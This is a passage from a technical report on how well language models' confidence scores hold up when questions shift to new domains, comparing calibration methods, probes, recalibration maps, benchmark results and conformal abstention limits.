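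|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
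| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

On TriviaQA, the smaller model ranked its answers as well as it did in mathematics, but its ECE was about three times as high. A recalibration map fitted to some labelled trivia questions could correct most of this miscalibration. On GPQA its ECE was similar, but its AUROC was only 0.585, which no order-preserving map could improve. The larger model kept both its calibration and much of its ranking on GPQA. On SimpleQA, where both models were wrong about 95% of the time, the trained confidence had a much worse Brier score than a constant confidence of 0.05.

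The training did help. On SimpleQA, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.789 with an ordinary correctness reward, 0.546 with the researchers' version of RLCR and 0.296 with CALIBER. The researchers chose each method's checkpoint using the same mathematics questions as the in-domain results, so those results probably look slightly better than they should. The figures for the other three datasets don't have this problem.

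A simplified version of Li and colleagues' method, which states a confidence only before reasoning, came close to score A in the 30-billion-parameter model. On mathematics, its ECE was 0.023, almost the best result, but its AUROC was 0.508. Its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA, 0.183 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on SimpleQA. Given the model's accuracy on each dataset, assigning every answer a confidence of 0.805 would reproduce all four ECEs to within 0.001. The score appeared calibrated on mathematics because the model happened to be right 83% of the time there.

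In-domain tests can also hide differences between training methods. Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that the confidence before reasoning was trained to predict whether one particular answer was correct, and the confidence after it to predict the average success rate. In the smaller model, this barely changed the ECE on mathematics (0.024 compared with 0.028), but raised it from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. They suggest that the confidence before reasoning teaches the model to notice signs of an unfamiliar or difficult question, but they haven't tested this.

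### Probes and assessor models on new subjects

Predictors that score confidence from outside the answering process can also be less reliable on questions unlike those used to fit them. Li and colleagues trained two such predictors on mathematics: a probe on the model's activations and an *assessor*, a separate language model that predicts from the question alone whether the first model will answer correctly. They compared both with CoCA, their method, which trains the model to state its confidence before it answers. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and factual questions.

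| Score | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, code | AUROC, factual | ECE, mathematics | ECE, code | ECE, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Probe | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| CoCA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The probe and the assessor ranked mathematics questions better than CoCA did but lost most of that ability on the other subjects, while CoCA's ranking hardly changed. The probe's ECE of 0.71 on code reflects underconfidence. The model solved 77% of the code problems, but the probe's ECE and Brier score are both consistent with a typical confidence of about 0.06. A system that used this probe with a threshold of 0.5 would have withheld nearly all of the programs, even though most were correct.

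CoCA's advantage did not extend to every measure. The probe was slightly better calibrated on factual questions, and CoCA's ECE in the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.09 on mathematics to 0.28 on code. We can infer little from this comparison about probes that read the finished answer, such as those that worked well for Zhang and colleagues, because all the predictors here had to estimate success from the question.

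CoCA applies the confidence reward only to the words that state the confidence, and the correctness reward only to the answer. When Li and colleagues applied the combined reward to the whole response instead, the AUROC changed little on mathematics (0.74 instead of 0.73) but was much lower on code (0.52 instead of 0.74). As with CALIBER's swapped targets, a test limited to mathematics would have missed the difference.

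### A recalibration map can become outdated

A developer who recalibrates a score assumes that the relation between score and accuracy will stay the same. Zollo and colleagues tested this assumption with their method, which fits a map to whether two answers to the same question agree. They fitted the map either on the dataset used for testing or on a different one. The mathematics datasets were PolyMath (multilingual) and GSM8K (grade-school problems), and the question-answering datasets were SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table shows the average ECE across models.

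| Score | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, other dataset | Question answering, same dataset | Question answering, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

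Recalibrating the token probability with a map from the other mathematics dataset made it worse, but on question answering, a map from another dataset removed more than a third of the error. Moving a map between groups of languages within PolyMath also helped, lowering the ECE from 0.135 to 0.081. A map from other questions can therefore be better or worse than none, and a developer can't tell which without some labels for the new questions.

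The learned score, which comes from the model's activations, held up better than token probability in all these tests. Agreement among 100 samples hardly changed, because it doesn't rely on a fitted map that can go out of date. The system measures it anew for each question, which takes a hundred times as much compute as a single answer.

### Frontier models on hard questions

Most of these experiments used small models. Two public benchmarks give figures for much stronger ones, but they measure different things.

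Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 expert-level questions. Each model has to give an answer and its confidence in that answer. The leaderboard reports accuracy and the *root mean square calibration error*, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. Squaring gives large gaps more weight than they have in ECE. For score C in the example of 1,000 questions, this error is 36 percentage points, while the ECE is 29.5.

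When the benchmark first appeared, models typically answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. The most accurate model on the leaderboard now gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39 points, and the next gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets 46.4% right but has an error of 51, according to the May 2026 results listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. So models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how overconfident they are.

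These errors do not show how overconfident the models are in ordinary use, because the organisers kept only questions that several leading models of the time had failed. This selection makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but on the 100 questions it failed, its accuracy is zero and its confidence is still 0.9. The effect should be weaker for newer models, which were not used in the selection, but it will remain if they make the same mistakes.

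*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that measures the decision to decline. It gives credit for a correct answer, deducts credit for a wrong one and leaves the score unchanged for a refusal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, reports a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Dividing this score by 100 gives the mean payoff at t = 0.5.

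Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. A user with t = 0.9 loses 9 points for each error, so the same answers would give that user a mean payoff of about 0.79 − 9 × 0.12 = −0.29, and even the best model on this test would have to decline more often to be worth using.

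The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2, this is about 12/21, or 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, because they almost always declined or gave a partial answer when they did not answer correctly. But a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the next lowest, 8%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

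Humanity's Last Exam does not reward a model for declining to answer, and AA-Omniscience does not record the model's confidence, so a user cannot compare it with a different threshold.

### Reweighting and fresh labels

If a developer knows how the mix of questions has changed, *reweighting* can correct the calibration without new labels. Each old answer gets a weight equal to its type's new share divided by its old share. In the two-type example, the easy type goes from two-thirds to one-third and has a weight of 0.5, and the hard type has a weight of 2. The weighted accuracy at a score of 0.8 is

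(200 × 0.5 × 0.95 + 100 × 2 × 0.50) / (200 × 0.5 + 100 × 2) = 195/300 = 65%

which is the accuracy on the new mix. The price is some precision, since the 300 weighted answers are worth about as much as 200 unweighted ones.

Reweighting works only if the old data contain every type of question in the new mix and the model's accuracy on each type has stayed the same. Labels from filings can't be reweighted to represent tweets if nothing in the filings resembles a tweet. Reweighting also doesn't change how the answers rank, because every answer moves from 0.8 to 0.65. If the developer can identify the types, a separate calibration map for each is better, because the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5 hold for any mix.

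Labelling some answers to the new questions requires fewer assumptions. If 65% of 100 labelled answers are correct, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, small enough to show that a stated confidence of 80% is too high. Fitting a new calibration map takes more labels. Moon's map, fitted on TriviaQA, lost points on PopQA, and even on familiar questions a map fitted to 100 answers did worse than refusing every question.

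Signals that don't require labels, such as a model's stated confidence, may not show which subject areas would benefit from a change of prompt. Okutomi had GPT-4.1 mini answer 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 subject areas, then tried a prompt that told it to check its answer critically and allowed it to abstain. The prompt reduced the average loss in medical epidemiology and social statistics but raised it in three areas, including technical standards. The model's error rate in each area, which requires labels, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with how much the prompt helped. The uncertainty in its stated confidence had a correlation of −0.07. With only 11 areas, the second estimate is very imprecise, but it gives developers no reason to rely on stated confidence to predict where the prompt will help.

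### Detecting a shift

Zheng and colleagues recommend running a detector for severe shift before applying any confidence threshold. Questions from a familiar domain would go through the usual threshold, and those from a very different one would go straight to a person. Zheng and colleagues name a statistical test by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan as a possible detector, but they did not build or test the system.

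In the two-type example, a detector that monitors only confidence scores would miss the change, because every answer has a confidence of 0.8 both before and after it. Monitoring the questions might reveal that the hard type had become more common. But the questions alone would not show whether accuracy had fallen, since a new style of question may be no harder for the model.

### What a guarantee is still worth

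Conformal abstention limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. That limit does not hold after a shift in the questions, but it may still be useful if the shift is bounded.

Suppose no type of question becomes more than B times as common as before, and the system behaves as before on each type. The share of questions with a wrong answer can then rise at most B-fold, so with B = 2 a 5% limit becomes 10%. Or suppose that a fraction d of the new questions is of an entirely unfamiliar kind and the rest are like the old ones. Even if the system answers all the unfamiliar ones wrongly, the limit becomes

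(1 − d) × α + d

With d = 10%, a 5% limit becomes 14.5%. Both calculations require the developer to know or assume the size of the shift.

A limit on the error rate among released answers, such as CIC's, can weaken faster because a shift may bring both more of the questions that lead to errors and fewer of those that lead to correct answers. If all the errors come from a type of question that doubles in frequency and all the correct answers come from a type that halves, an error rate of 5% among released answers rises to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.475), or about 17%.

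Zollo and colleagues' guarantee that confidence matches agreement also no longer holds when the questions differ from those used for calibration. Even when they don't differ, the guarantee is loose, because its bound shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of calibration questions, so halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many questions.

To restore a full guarantee, a developer has to choose the threshold again using labelled questions from the new source. There may be no safe threshold. For Qwen on tweets, no score could be used to pick out a usefully large set of correct sentences, so a method such as CIC would probably find no threshold that meets a strict target.
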